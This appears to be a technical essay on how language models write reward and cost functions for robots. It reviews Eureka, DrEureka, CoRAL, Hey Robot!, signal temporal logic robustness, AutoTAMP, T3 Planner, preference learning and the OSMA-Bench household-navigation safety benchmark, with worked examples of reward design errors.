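Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, let GPT-4 write the entire reward function, including the terms. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions, but not the simulator's own reward. The loop then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement-learning program trains a policy on each function that runs.
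3. A separate task score, written by engineers, ranks the policies. For many tasks it only records success or failure.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function, its task score and the value of each reward term at several points during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions of that function, and the loop repeats for five rounds.

The values in step 4 help because a low task score doesn't show which term caused the problem. If one term hardly changes during training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Li and colleagues report that removing this feedback lowered the average score by 28.6% on one of the two sets of tasks.

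Ma and colleagues print one function with its revisions, for a hand that has to turn an object to a target position. In the first version as printed, the reward increases with the distance between the fingertips and the object, so the hand gets a higher reward for staying away from it. A revision corrects this. Another revision adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which looks like this with shorter names:

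```python
penalty = torch.where(speed > 0.5,
                      torch.exp(-5.0 * (speed - 0.5)), 0.0)
```

The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and jumps to almost 1 just above it. It then falls to 0.08 at a speed of 1.0 and to less than 0.01 at 1.5, so the function penalizes an object that is slightly too fast far more than one that is spinning wildly. Eureka's loop may not detect this error, because it evaluates the whole function by the trained policy's task score, and this penalty has a weight of only 0.2. An automated test that compares the penalty at two speeds above 0.5 would reveal the error.

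### Eureka against human-written rewards

In the paper's detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on all nine simulated tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's summary gives 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka's rewards were better, so that figure appears to include ties. The summary also gives an average normalized improvement of 52%.

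The comparison was unfair in both directions. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka ran five times per task, could train up to 400 policies, and selected rewards by the same task score used in the final comparison, while the human rewards were taken unchanged from the benchmarks. I therefore read the result as evidence for GPT-4 combined with a large search, not as evidence that its first attempt is better than an expert's.

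*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives some idea of how much the search matters. It compared six published methods, including Eureka, with matched training budgets. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight reward functions passed the code checks, but the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the functions are weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjust the weights.

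The study also tested 30 design choices from this and later methods. Only four clearly helped, including ranking candidates by task success and giving the language model a summary of the feedback. The REvolve method did best on three of the four sets of tasks, but none of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

### A reward for drinking forever

Human experts also write rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. They cite an audit of driving rewards that found the same practice in every publication it covered. Driving rewards also come up under cost settings in self-driving cars.

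Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward for a very simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. One participant submitted this reward, shown here as code:

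```python
def reward(hungry, thirsty):
    if hungry:
        return -1.0 if thirsty else 0.3
    return -0.35 if thirsty else 1.0
```

The participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as the best of the four states and being both as the worst. That ranking looks sensible, but the agent gets the highest total reward by standing at the water and drinking forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The table covers a lucky trip on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. The agent then eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average. The calculation assumes that an agent that keeps drinking doesn't get thirsty.

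| Part of the trip | Steps | Participant's reward | 1 point per step without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 | 10 |
| Walk back to the water | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 2.35 | 10 |
| Keep drinking instead | 28 | 8.4 | 0 |

The error is the 0.3 reward for being hungry but not thirsty. It's small compared with the 1.0 for the best state, but the agent can collect it at every step without risk. A robot arm's reward can have the same problem if it includes points for keeping the gripper near a drawer handle. If the points for opening the drawer are too low, the arm gets more by waiting at the handle until time runs out.

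Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. Someone who tested only the easier layouts could miss the mistake. Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how people think about rewards. While designing rewards, 83% of the participants judged how good each state was, but only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

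### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward function that encodes the task correctly can still be hard to learn from, and how hard depends on the learning program. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting of the learning program and ranked the functions again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. When they compared four learning programs on 107 functions written by study participants, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

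One reward function produced an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. Thirty more runs with each algorithm confirmed the difference.

The participants often chose badly among their own functions. With DDQN, one participant tried a function that averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, then submitted another that averaged 1,031. Booth and colleagues found this kind of overfitting in 15 of the 22 cases they could assess. But their test was fairly easy to fail, because a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier function clearly beat the submitted one on any of three standard programs, even if the submitted one was the best choice for the participant's own settings.

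These results also apply to Eureka, which keeps the learning program and its settings fixed while it searches for a reward. The reward it selects may be the best only for that set-up, so anyone who reuses the code with a different learning program should test it again.

### High scores for unwanted movement

Eureka's search also depends on the task score, which can itself be wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 67 policies learned to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but both human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, which hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these scored similarly. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward and not just in how the policies had learned.

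In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It did badly on a second written score, for human preferences, which detected the problem the first score missed. Watching a video might not have helped, since force is hard to see. In this set of assistive tasks, the raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed the task correlated with the benchmark score at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 for simpler tabletop tasks. Both raters were study authors, but few people would call the scratching policy acceptable.

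### What DrEureka changed for real robots

Policies that push the motors too hard can score well in simulation but fail on a real robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) changes Eureka in three ways to prevent this.

The prompt asks the language model to include terms for safety, such as smooth and stable movement. Ma and colleagues could have added these terms to a finished reward, but too heavy a penalty can leave the robot hardly moving. Writing all the terms together lets the language model balance them, and the search then tests the result. The safety terms remain penalties, so a policy that strains the motors more can still score higher if it gains enough speed.

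Next, the system checks how much the simulated physics can change before the first policy fails. It varies one property at a time, such as friction, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. Because it doesn't test combinations, it can miss failures that occur only when, for example, the floor is slippery and the load is heavy.

Finally, the language model chooses which properties to vary during training, and over what range within those limits. The policy then trains on many versions of the physics, which makes it more likely to work on a real robot. Li and colleagues list the speeds that a real Go1, a small four-legged robot, reached with different versions of the method:

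| Training | Forward speed |
|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, no safety instruction, fixed physics | 0.0 m/s |
| DrEureka's reward, fixed physics | 1.21 m/s |
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 m/s |
| DrEureka's reward and ranges, best policy | 1.83 m/s |

Most of the improvement over plain Eureka appeared before the physics was varied, so the reward mattered a great deal. The limits on the physics also mattered, because without them 15 of the 16 sets of ranges the language model proposed led to jerky or unsafe movement on the real robot.

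Across several kinds of ground, DrEureka's policies were 34% faster than the human design and travelled 20% farther. A robot hand turned a cube nearly 300% more often in a fixed time. The Go1 also learned to balance on a real yoga ball for minutes, a task with no earlier human design. Policies trained on different ranges are hard to compare in simulation, so Ma and colleagues tested all of them on the real robot. The figures for the best policy are therefore somewhat optimistic, and the paper also gives the average.

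### Adapting the cost during the task

DrEureka prepares a policy for many possible conditions before the robot starts. CoRAL instead changes its cost function and its estimates of the physics while the robot works. Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026), in *CoRAL*, designed it for tasks that depend on contact forces, such as flipping an object by pushing it against a wall. For a task like this, the language model might write the cost

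$$J=\sum_t\Big[w_d\lVert p_{\text{target}}-p_{\text{obj}}(t)\rVert^2+w_c\,c_t+w_u\lVert u_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term is the object's squared distance from its target. In the second, $c_t$ is 0 during contact and 1 otherwise. The third penalizes large movement commands. The language model can also write other terms, or divide the task into stages with a separate cost for each. It suggests where to touch the object too, but this is a soft preference, so the planner can choose a better point nearby.

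The planner uses a form of model predictive control (MPC) that simulates many random variations of its current plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. If three variations cost 1, 2 and 5 and the planner's sensitivity setting is 1, their weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%. The planner replans ten times a second, while the language model runs separately, about once a second.

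A vision-language model first estimates the object's mass and friction from an image. If several attempts fail, the language model can use the record of them to change these estimates, the weights or the whole strategy. For example, if a box moves less than the planner predicted, it can raise the mass estimate. Language to Rewards had no such step and would have kept planning as if the box were lighter than it was.

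This requires distinguishing a specification error from a wrong model of motion, which isn't always easy. If the box doesn't move, its estimated mass may be too low, or the penalty on large movements may be too high. Changing either one can produce a harder push, so success doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. CoRAL also stores successful cost functions for later tasks, so the robot could reuse a wrong correction on a different box.

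Cicek and colleagues report that CoRAL raised success rates by over 50% on average in unfamiliar contact tasks, compared with VLAs and other planners based on large pre-trained models. CoRAL had an important information advantage because it receives an exact three-dimensional model of every object. The result supports the whole system of tracking, planning and adaptation, of which the written cost is only one part.

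### Changing the cost and keeping the constraints

*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) lets users change a mobile robot's cost function while it drives, but not its constraints, which cover the robot's motion and collisions with people and fixed obstacles. GPT-4o-mini first checks whether the current cost function can handle a request. For "be faster", it changes only the numbers in that function, but for "follow the closest human", it writes a new one. Changing the numbers takes about three seconds, and writing a new function takes about seven.

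Language models are unreliable at setting weights directly, so GPT-4o-mini rates the importance of each term from 0 to 10. The program then divides each rating by the average rating. This keeps the weights in proportion, but it can cancel the change the user asked for. Suppose the cost has two terms for staying on a path, one for speed and two for smooth driving, all rated 5, so every weight is 1. The user says "be smoother", and the model raises the smoothness ratings to 7 but also the path ratings to 9. The average is now 7.4, so the smoothness weights fall to 0.95. This kind of error occurred in two of ten attempts at this request.

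The system passed almost all the other tests of single requests, including all ten attempts at "take more distance to humans". But one of ten attempts at maximising the distance to the closest person produced a cost function that minimised that distance.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues then ran the whole system in a simulated corridor with pedestrians, ten times for each of six instructions. Four of them show what the requests changed:

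| Added instruction | Duration | Average speed | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 s | 2.49 m/s | 0.22 m |
| Drive carefully | 24.1 s | 1.38 m/s | 0.15 m |
| You are in a hospital | 23.6 s | 1.41 m/s | 0.25 m |
| Try to stay at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 19.8 s | 1.74 m/s | 1.16 m |

None of the 60 runs ended in a collision. But with "drive carefully" added, the robot moved more slowly and also came closer to people than with no added instruction. A user who says "carefully" near pedestrians probably also expects the robot to keep more distance, yet judged by average speed alone, the request would seem to have worked.

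The robot also came closer than the 1.5 m specified in the last instruction. This can happen with a penalty, but the generated code may have contributed. The example in the paper compares the squared distance with the safe distance, not its square. With a setting of 1.5, the threshold would be the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22 m, which is close to the measured 1.16 m. As printed, the term also applies when the robot is too far away instead of too close, which is probably a misprint, since the robot did keep some distance.

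The fixed constraints only partly limit the damage such errors can do. They represent the robot and each person as circles that may touch but not overlap, so a robot with a reversed cost could drive right up to someone without breaking any constraint. If people need a minimum clearance whatever the user asks for, an engineer has to build it into the constraint, for example by making the circles larger.

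## Rules about order and time

The requests that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested mostly concern how a robot drives at each moment, such as its speed or its distance from people. Other instructions depend on what has already happened. An example is "visit the charger within 60 seconds, and never enter the kitchen before the door is closed". If the robot is in the kitchen, its position alone doesn't show whether it has broken this rule.

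### Why a sum over states loses the order

Suppose the robot starts in a hall, from which it can drive to the door and close it, or drive into the kitchen. It could take either of these routes:

- hall, door, hall, kitchen, hall
- hall, kitchen, hall, door, hall

Only the route that starts with the door obeys the rule. But both routes visit the same places and make the same four moves in a different order. A cost that adds up one value for each place or move gives both routes the same total, whether an engineer writes the values or a program learns them. Reinforcement learning often gives later steps less weight, which would separate the two totals. But that would only lower the cost of visiting the kitchen the later the robot goes there, even if the door was closed from the start.

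The solution is to add a record of past events to the state. In code that runs once a second, it could look like this:

```python
door_was_closed = door_was_closed or door_is_closed
charged = charged or (place == "charger" and t <= 60)

cost = 0
if place == "kitchen" and not door_was_closed:
    cost += 100
if t == 60 and not charged:
    cost += 100
```

The instruction allows the robot to enter after someone has reopened the door, but code that checked only whether the door is closed now would also penalize that entry.

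The record makes planning harder, because the planner has to treat the same place with a different history as a different state. With 61 clock readings and two yes-or-no records, each place becomes up to 244 states. Storing the full sequence of recent states adds far more. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) adds the most recent states to the current one. With 20 places and a history of five steps, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible histories. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) calls this impractical for real robots with many states and long time limits, and achieves faster learning with a more compact record. Some rules need no record. For "never enter the bedroom", a penalty on the bedroom is enough, because every moment there breaks the rule.

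### What the expressivity theorems claim

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this limit in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some environments and tasks have no Markov reward that gives the right result. The proof assumes a finite number of states and deterministic rewards and policies.

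One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. If the state is only the robot's position, no reward makes exactly these four policies the best. To see why, suppose a robot shuttles between two rooms and turns left or right in each, and the user wants it to turn left in exactly one of them. Let L₁ and R₁ be the total rewards for turning left and right in room 1, and L₂ and R₂ those for room 2.

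| Policy | Total reward | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Left in room 1, right in room 2 | L₁ + R₂ | Yes |
| Right in room 1, left in room 2 | R₁ + L₂ | Yes |
| Left in both | L₁ + L₂ | No |
| Right in both | R₁ + R₂ | No |

The two wanted policies together earn L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do the two unwanted ones, so no choice of the four numbers can make both wanted policies earn more than both unwanted ones. Using several rewards avoids the problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards, each with its own minimum, can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In this example, one reward could count left turns and another right turns, with a minimum of one each per round.

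The theorem doesn't rule out rewards for order and time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. If the robot's state included the direction of its last move, a reward could penalize any change of direction. An engineer therefore has to choose the state with the rule in mind.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given environment and task, or reports that none exists. But they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. A reward that correctly encodes a rule in one home may therefore fail in another, even if some other reward would work there.

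*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. One of the 17 is linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" but no clock times. It ranks policies by their probability of satisfying a formula. The paper proves that linear temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express rankings that the other can't.

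A tiny change in a robot's policy can cause a sudden jump in the probability that it satisfies a temporal logic rule. Suppose a robot sets off for the charger with the same probability at every step. If that probability is above zero, however small, the robot satisfies "eventually visit the charger" with probability 1. If it is zero, the robot never goes. The value of a policy under a Markov reward changes only gradually as the policy changes, so it can't reproduce this jump. The difference matters little for the charger instruction, because a 60-second deadline removes the jump.

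Markov rewards can rank three routes that take 50 seconds, 70 seconds and ten minutes. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false for each route, so at least two of them must tie. The difference between 70 seconds and ten minutes is important for a robot that is going to miss its deadline anyway.

Subramani and colleagues also cover reward machines, which switch between reward functions depending on what has happened so far, much like the code with `door_was_closed`. Reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can and more, but they still can't express the jump. Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 options is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. They consider only policies that act on the current state, and not all of their results carry over to robots that act on their history.

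### Always, eventually and until

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and works directly with measured quantities such as distances. It has three main operators:

| Operator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Always, G[0,60] p | p is true at every moment from 0 to 60 seconds |
| Eventually, F[0,60] p | p is true at some moment from 0 to 60 seconds |
| Until, p U[0,60] q | q becomes true at some moment from 0 to 60 seconds, and p is true up to then |

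An engineer might write the instruction about the charger and the door as

$$F_{[0,60]}\,\text{charger}\;\wedge\;\big(\neg\,\text{kitchen}\;\,U_{[0,60]}\;\,\text{closed}\big)$$

where ∧ is "and" and ¬ is "not". But this is stricter than the instruction, because "until" requires the door to close within 60 seconds. A robot that charges in the hall, never enters the kitchen and leaves the door open obeys the instruction and breaks the formula. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) includes an operator for the past, "once", which avoids this. The rule then becomes "always, if the robot is in the kitchen, the door was closed once", which matches the record in the code.

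### Computing the robustness score

A formula that is only true or false gives a planner no sense of how close a trajectory is to the limit. STL therefore also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a trajectory meets or breaks a rule. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the basic guarantee: a positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the rule, and a negative score means that it breaks it. A score of exactly zero leaves the question open. The calculation works as follows:

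- For a condition such as "at most 0.5 m away", the score is the limit minus the measured value.
- "And" and "always" take the smallest of the scores they combine.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the largest.
- "Until" considers each moment at which q might take over from p. It takes the smaller of q's score at that moment and p's lowest score up to then, and keeps the largest result.

Suppose the charger is inside the kitchen, so the robot has to close the door in any case. "At the charger" means within 0.5 m, and "closed" means a gap of at most 2 cm. The trajectory has three points, with values in metres.

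| Time | Distance to charger | Door gap | Score: at charger | Score: outside kitchen | Score: door closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.0 | 0.80 | −3.5 | 2.0 | −0.78 |
| 30 s | 2.0 | 0.00 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 60 s | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.02 |

"Eventually at the charger" scores 0.2, the largest value in its column. "Outside the kitchen until the door is closed" has values of −0.78, 0.02 and −1.0 at the three moments, so it scores 0.02, again the largest. Joining the two with "and" gives the smaller score, so the trajectory scores 0.02 and satisfies the instruction. If the robot had stopped 0.7 m from the charger, the score would have been −0.2.

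The example also shows some weaknesses of the score. A closed door can never score more than 0.02, so the whole instruction can't either. A planner that maximises the score gains nothing by bringing the robot closer to the charger, because the term with the smallest range determines the result. The distances also don't show that the robot reached the charger at the last permitted moment. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a separate measure, temporal robustness, which covers delays and early arrivals. This trajectory has no margin for delay by that measure.

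Small differences in the definition of "until" can change the verdict. Suppose the door closes only at 60 seconds, when the robot is already in the kitchen. The formula in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires the robot to be outside at that moment too, so the score is −0.78. The 2019 paper's wording only requires the robot to be outside before that moment, and the score is 0.02 because none of the earlier sampled points is in the kitchen. Sampling more often would show the robot entering too early and make the score negative under both definitions.

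A planner can require a positive score, which makes the rule a hard constraint, or treat the score as a reward. It can also apply a written rule to a learned motion. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) takes skills a robot has learned from demonstrations and adjusts them to satisfy STL rules.

If a robot can't obey every rule at once, the planner in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* uses a ranking of the rules. A single cost that gives the most important rule a very large weight is not always equivalent to a ranking. Subramani and colleagues point out that some strict rankings can't be represented by any single number.

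### Translating instructions into temporal logic

Few users would write these formulas themselves. *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate instructions into STL, and a planner then searches for a route that satisfies the formula. A simple program checks the formula's grammar and returns any mistakes to the language model for correction, up to five times. After planning, the language model is given the plan's rooms and arrival times, checks whether they match the original instruction, and revises the formula if they don't.

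This second check tests the plan rather than the formula, so it can miss a mistake in the formula that doesn't affect that route. If the translation omits the rule about the kitchen but the shortest route avoids the kitchen anyway, the plan looks correct. The error would appear only if the robot used the same formula from a different starting point.

Chen and colleagues compared AutoTAMP with a method in which the language model chose the sequence of rooms itself and received feedback about impossible steps. The table gives success rates with GPT-4.

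| Task | Language model plans directly | Translation, no corrections | AutoTAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, soft time limit | 92.0% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
| House, hard time limit | 49.0% | 42.0% | 82.0% |
| Collecting keys to open doors | 0.0% | 42.7% | 87.7% |

With a soft time limit, direct planning did better. The robot could drive straight between any two positions in the house, so planning was easy and translation only added a chance of error. A hard limit, set at the time the correct route takes at 80% of top speed, nearly halved the success rate of direct planning. It barely affected AutoTAMP, whose planner accounts for the deadline when choosing the route. So translation is worth the extra errors if a deadline or the order of events really matters, but it may not be otherwise.

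The 200 test cases for the house came from only ten original instructions, which GPT-4 reworded, so the results may depend heavily on those ten. All the test environments were two-dimensional maps with known rooms. Chen and colleagues also note that planning took a long time and that the planner isn't immediately suitable for robot arms.

A planner that works from a formula can also detect impossible instructions. Li and colleagues describe a test of a similar translation system, Lang2LTL, on a real four-legged robot. Lang2LTL correctly interpreted 52 navigation commands, and the planner rejected the 12 that were impossible. Code as Policies gave acceptable results for 23 of the 52 and didn't explicitly recognise the impossible ones, though it handled reworded commands better.

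### T3 Planner's checks

In AutoTAMP, the language model writes the rule and a conventional planner finds the route. Li and Zhao (2025), in *T^3 Planner*, had language models produce the route as well and used the robustness score to accept it or send it back:

1. A language model writes a sequence of subgoals. The checker calculates the robustness score without the time limits, and a negative score sends the sequence back.
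2. A language model assigns a time to each subgoal. The checker now includes the time limits, and a negative score sends the times back.
3. A language model writes a controller in Python, which steers the robot from one subgoal to the next. The controller has to run without syntax errors and get a positive score in a set of simulated cases that experts prepared.
4. If the final trajectory fails its check, the process starts again with new subgoals.

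For the charger instruction, a sequence that put the kitchen before the door would fail in step 1, and a correctly ordered sequence that reached the charger after 75 seconds would fail in step 2. Because the system checks the order first, it doesn't have to calculate times for routes in the wrong order.

| System | Household | Keys and doors | Navigation with recharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTAMP, GPT-4o | 56.7% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
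| T3 Planner, GPT-4o | 91.7% | 91.6% | 83.7% |
| T3 Planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| T3 Planner, small Qwen3-4B model | 92.5% | 97.2% | 92.3% |

T3 Planner had an advantage in this comparison because it received formulas that people trained in formal methods had already checked. AutoTAMP had to translate the instructions itself, and Li and Zhao found that most of its failures came from translation errors. The gap is therefore probably due at least as much to correct formulas as to repeated checking. Most of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of successes on the test sets of 300 or 400 instructions, so the number of runs they represent is unclear.

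When Li and Zhao removed the formula from the prompt for the subgoals, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 96% to 22% in the keys and doors scenario, but only slightly in the other two scenarios. The formula seems to help most when one step has to come before another, perhaps partly because it states requirements that the instruction only implies.

The robustness check can't detect a requirement that is missing from the formula. Li and colleagues note that formal guarantees hold only relative to the specification and the model of the system. In a separate test with 20 complex household instructions, success ranged from 60% for GPT-4o to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the stronger models' failures came from overlooking implicit requirements. Li and Zhao ran all their tests in two-dimensional simulations.

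### Learning preferences as soft planning constraints

A user may not think to mention that she likes the fruit on the table before the plates. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, keep the task itself as a fixed, hard goal and learn only such preferences. Their planner uses PDDL, a language that describes a task by its goal and the actions available. A preference about order could look like this:

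```
(preference fruit-first
  (sometime-before (on plate table) (on fruit table)))
```

If a plate ever reaches the table, fruit should have been there earlier. The planner may break this rule for a penalty, but it must set the table.

Narcomey and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot setting a table in a kitchen. The preferences covered whether cabinets and other containers end up open or closed, how many of them the robot operates, and the order of the subtasks. Engineers wrote the options for each preference, and a neural network learned to predict a user's preferred options from their answers to ten queries. In each query, the user sees two trajectories that both complete the task and picks one or states no preference.

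One answer is usually ambiguous. A user who prefers a trajectory in which the robot closes the cabinets and serves the snacks first may care about the cabinets, the snacks or both. Several queries together can narrow this down, but people don't always choose consistently, so the simulated users sometimes picked the trajectory that suited them less. The table shows how often a prediction was right about all three aspects, using the best network for each level of noise in the users' choices.

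| Noise in the answers | Neural network | Random pick among preferences that fit every answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 90% |
| Low | 65% | 53% |
| Typical | 22% | 7% |
| High | 17% | 6% |

With perfect answers, simple elimination beats the network. Elimination does worse with noise because a single wrong answer can rule out the user's true preferences. At the typical noise level, though, the network is also wrong about at least one aspect in 78% of cases. If the errors were independent, it would get each aspect right about 60% of the time. No real users took part, so results with people may differ.

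The method learns what a user prefers but not how strongly, because all three aspects have the same fixed importance. Suppose every cabinet starts open, and the user wants them closed but also wants the robot to operate as few as possible. The planner can't satisfy both preferences, and it can't infer from her ten answers which one matters more.

The result is a short list of named preferences, unlike the weights of a neural cost function. A user could read that the robot expects her to want the cabinets left open and correct that line without answering more queries. Narcomey and colleagues didn't test this, but it could be a useful addition because so many predictions were wrong in at least one aspect.

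## Clearance and speed near people, fragile objects and bins

Most people would want a household robot to give a crawling baby more room than a bin, and to slow down near the baby. Language models give much the same answer when asked. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots that use such models also drive that way, and found that none did so reliably. For the robots that followed written code, the researchers traced part of the problem to a few numbers in the program.

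### The same kitchen with a different obstacle

The benchmark, OSMA-Bench, has 625 tasks in simulated kitchens. In each task, a wheeled robot drives between two places, such as the fridge and the sink, and passes one of 18 obstacles.

| Tier | Obstacles | Result of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Living | Person, boy, girl, baby, dog, cat | Injury |
| Fragile | Wine, water, hot chocolate, vase, floor pot, table lamp | Breakage or a spill |
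| Robust | Bin, delivery box, cushion, cardboard box, crate, bag | Little or no damage |

Seven routes in each of five kitchen layouts give 35 settings. Within a setting, the furniture, the route and the obstacle's position stay the same, so if the robot drives differently past the baby than past the bin, the type of obstacle is the likely reason. The obstacle's size can still affect the comparison, because even though distances are measured from surface to surface, a person leaves a narrower gap to drive through than a glass of water does.

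Bae and colleagues chose the order of the tiers themselves, drawing on safety standards and on research about robots near people. Living obstacles rank highest partly because they might move unexpectedly, although none moves during a task.

### The Semantic Sensitivity Index

The Semantic Sensitivity Index runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently a robot's caution follows the order of the tiers. It uses seven measurements of each run. One is the smallest distance to the obstacle. The others are the average and maximum of three ratios: speed, acceleration and jerk, each divided by the distance to the obstacle at that moment. The ratios count only while the robot is within 1.25 m of the obstacle. A robot moving at 0.4 m/s when it is 0.8 m from the obstacle has a speed ratio of 0.5. Halving the distance or doubling the speed raises the ratio to 1.0.

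For each setting and each measurement, the calculation averages the runs in each tier and compares the tiers in pairs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{pairs in the expected order}-\text{pairs in the reverse order}}{3}$$

Without ties, the score can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. The index is the average score over all settings and measurements, and it should be near 0 for a robot that ignores the type of obstacle. The example below uses one model's averages over many settings as if they came from a single kitchen.

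| Measurement | Robust | Fragile | Living | Pairs in the expected order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 0.35 m | 0.48 m | 0.44 m | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Average speed ratio | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

The robot keeps less distance from living obstacles than from fragile ones, so one pair is in the wrong order. If the index used only these two measurements, it would be 0.67.

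Because only the order counts, clearances of 40, 41 and 42 cm get the same score as clearances of 20, 50 and 90 cm. The measurements also overlap, because a robot that always drives at the same speed can still get a perfect score for its speed ratio by keeping further away from the obstacles that need more caution.

### Code, waypoints and VLAs

The benchmark covers three ways of producing the motion:

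- **Code.** A VLM writes a program in the style of VoxPoser, adapted to a flat map of the floor. For each obstacle, the program can set a clearance, a speed and the radius of the zone in which that speed applies. A search then finds a short path that stays outside the clearance.
- **Waypoints.** In a method called PIVOT, a VLM sees an overhead image with 12 to 20 numbered points on the floor. It chooses among them over three rounds to settle on the next place to drive to, and a separate query sets the speed. No number for clearance appears anywhere.
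- **VLAs.** Four published models control the robot directly.

The same eight VLMs produced the results for code and for waypoints.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Collision-free share of those runs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.5–99.7% | 94.9–99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |
| Waypoints | 47.8–96.2% | 77.8–89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| VLAs | 28.1–69.2% | 40.6–57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |

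Bae and colleagues compare models only within a group, so this table is not a ranking of the methods. The VLAs received images only from three cameras on the robot, while the VLMs had a view of the whole room from above. Two of the seven routes also ended at a door or a person, which were not among the destinations in the original kitchen navigation task. Each VLA reached the goal in at most 12.2% of runs on either of these routes, compared with 38.7% to 93.7% on the other five.

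The VLAs' index values are the least reliable in the table. The index includes only tasks that every model in a group completed without a collision, so that all the models are scored on the same tasks. For the VLAs, such tasks covered only 6 of the 35 settings, and the values varied widely between repeated runs. With every run included, even those with collisions, the four VLAs score between −0.054 and −0.023. The data are therefore more consistent with the VLAs ignoring the type of obstacle than with them taking more risks around babies than around bins.

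The difference between code and waypoints is easier to interpret because both methods used the same eight VLMs. Over all runs, each model had a higher index when it wrote code. Bae and colleagues suspect that this is because the code has to include a clearance for each obstacle, whereas in PIVOT the clearance is implicit in the choice of points. That seems plausible, though the two methods also differ in how they plan the path.

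None of this compares code with a learned cost function, because VLAs don't have one. To compare them directly, someone would have to keep the map and planner and replace the program's clearances with values learned from people's corrections.

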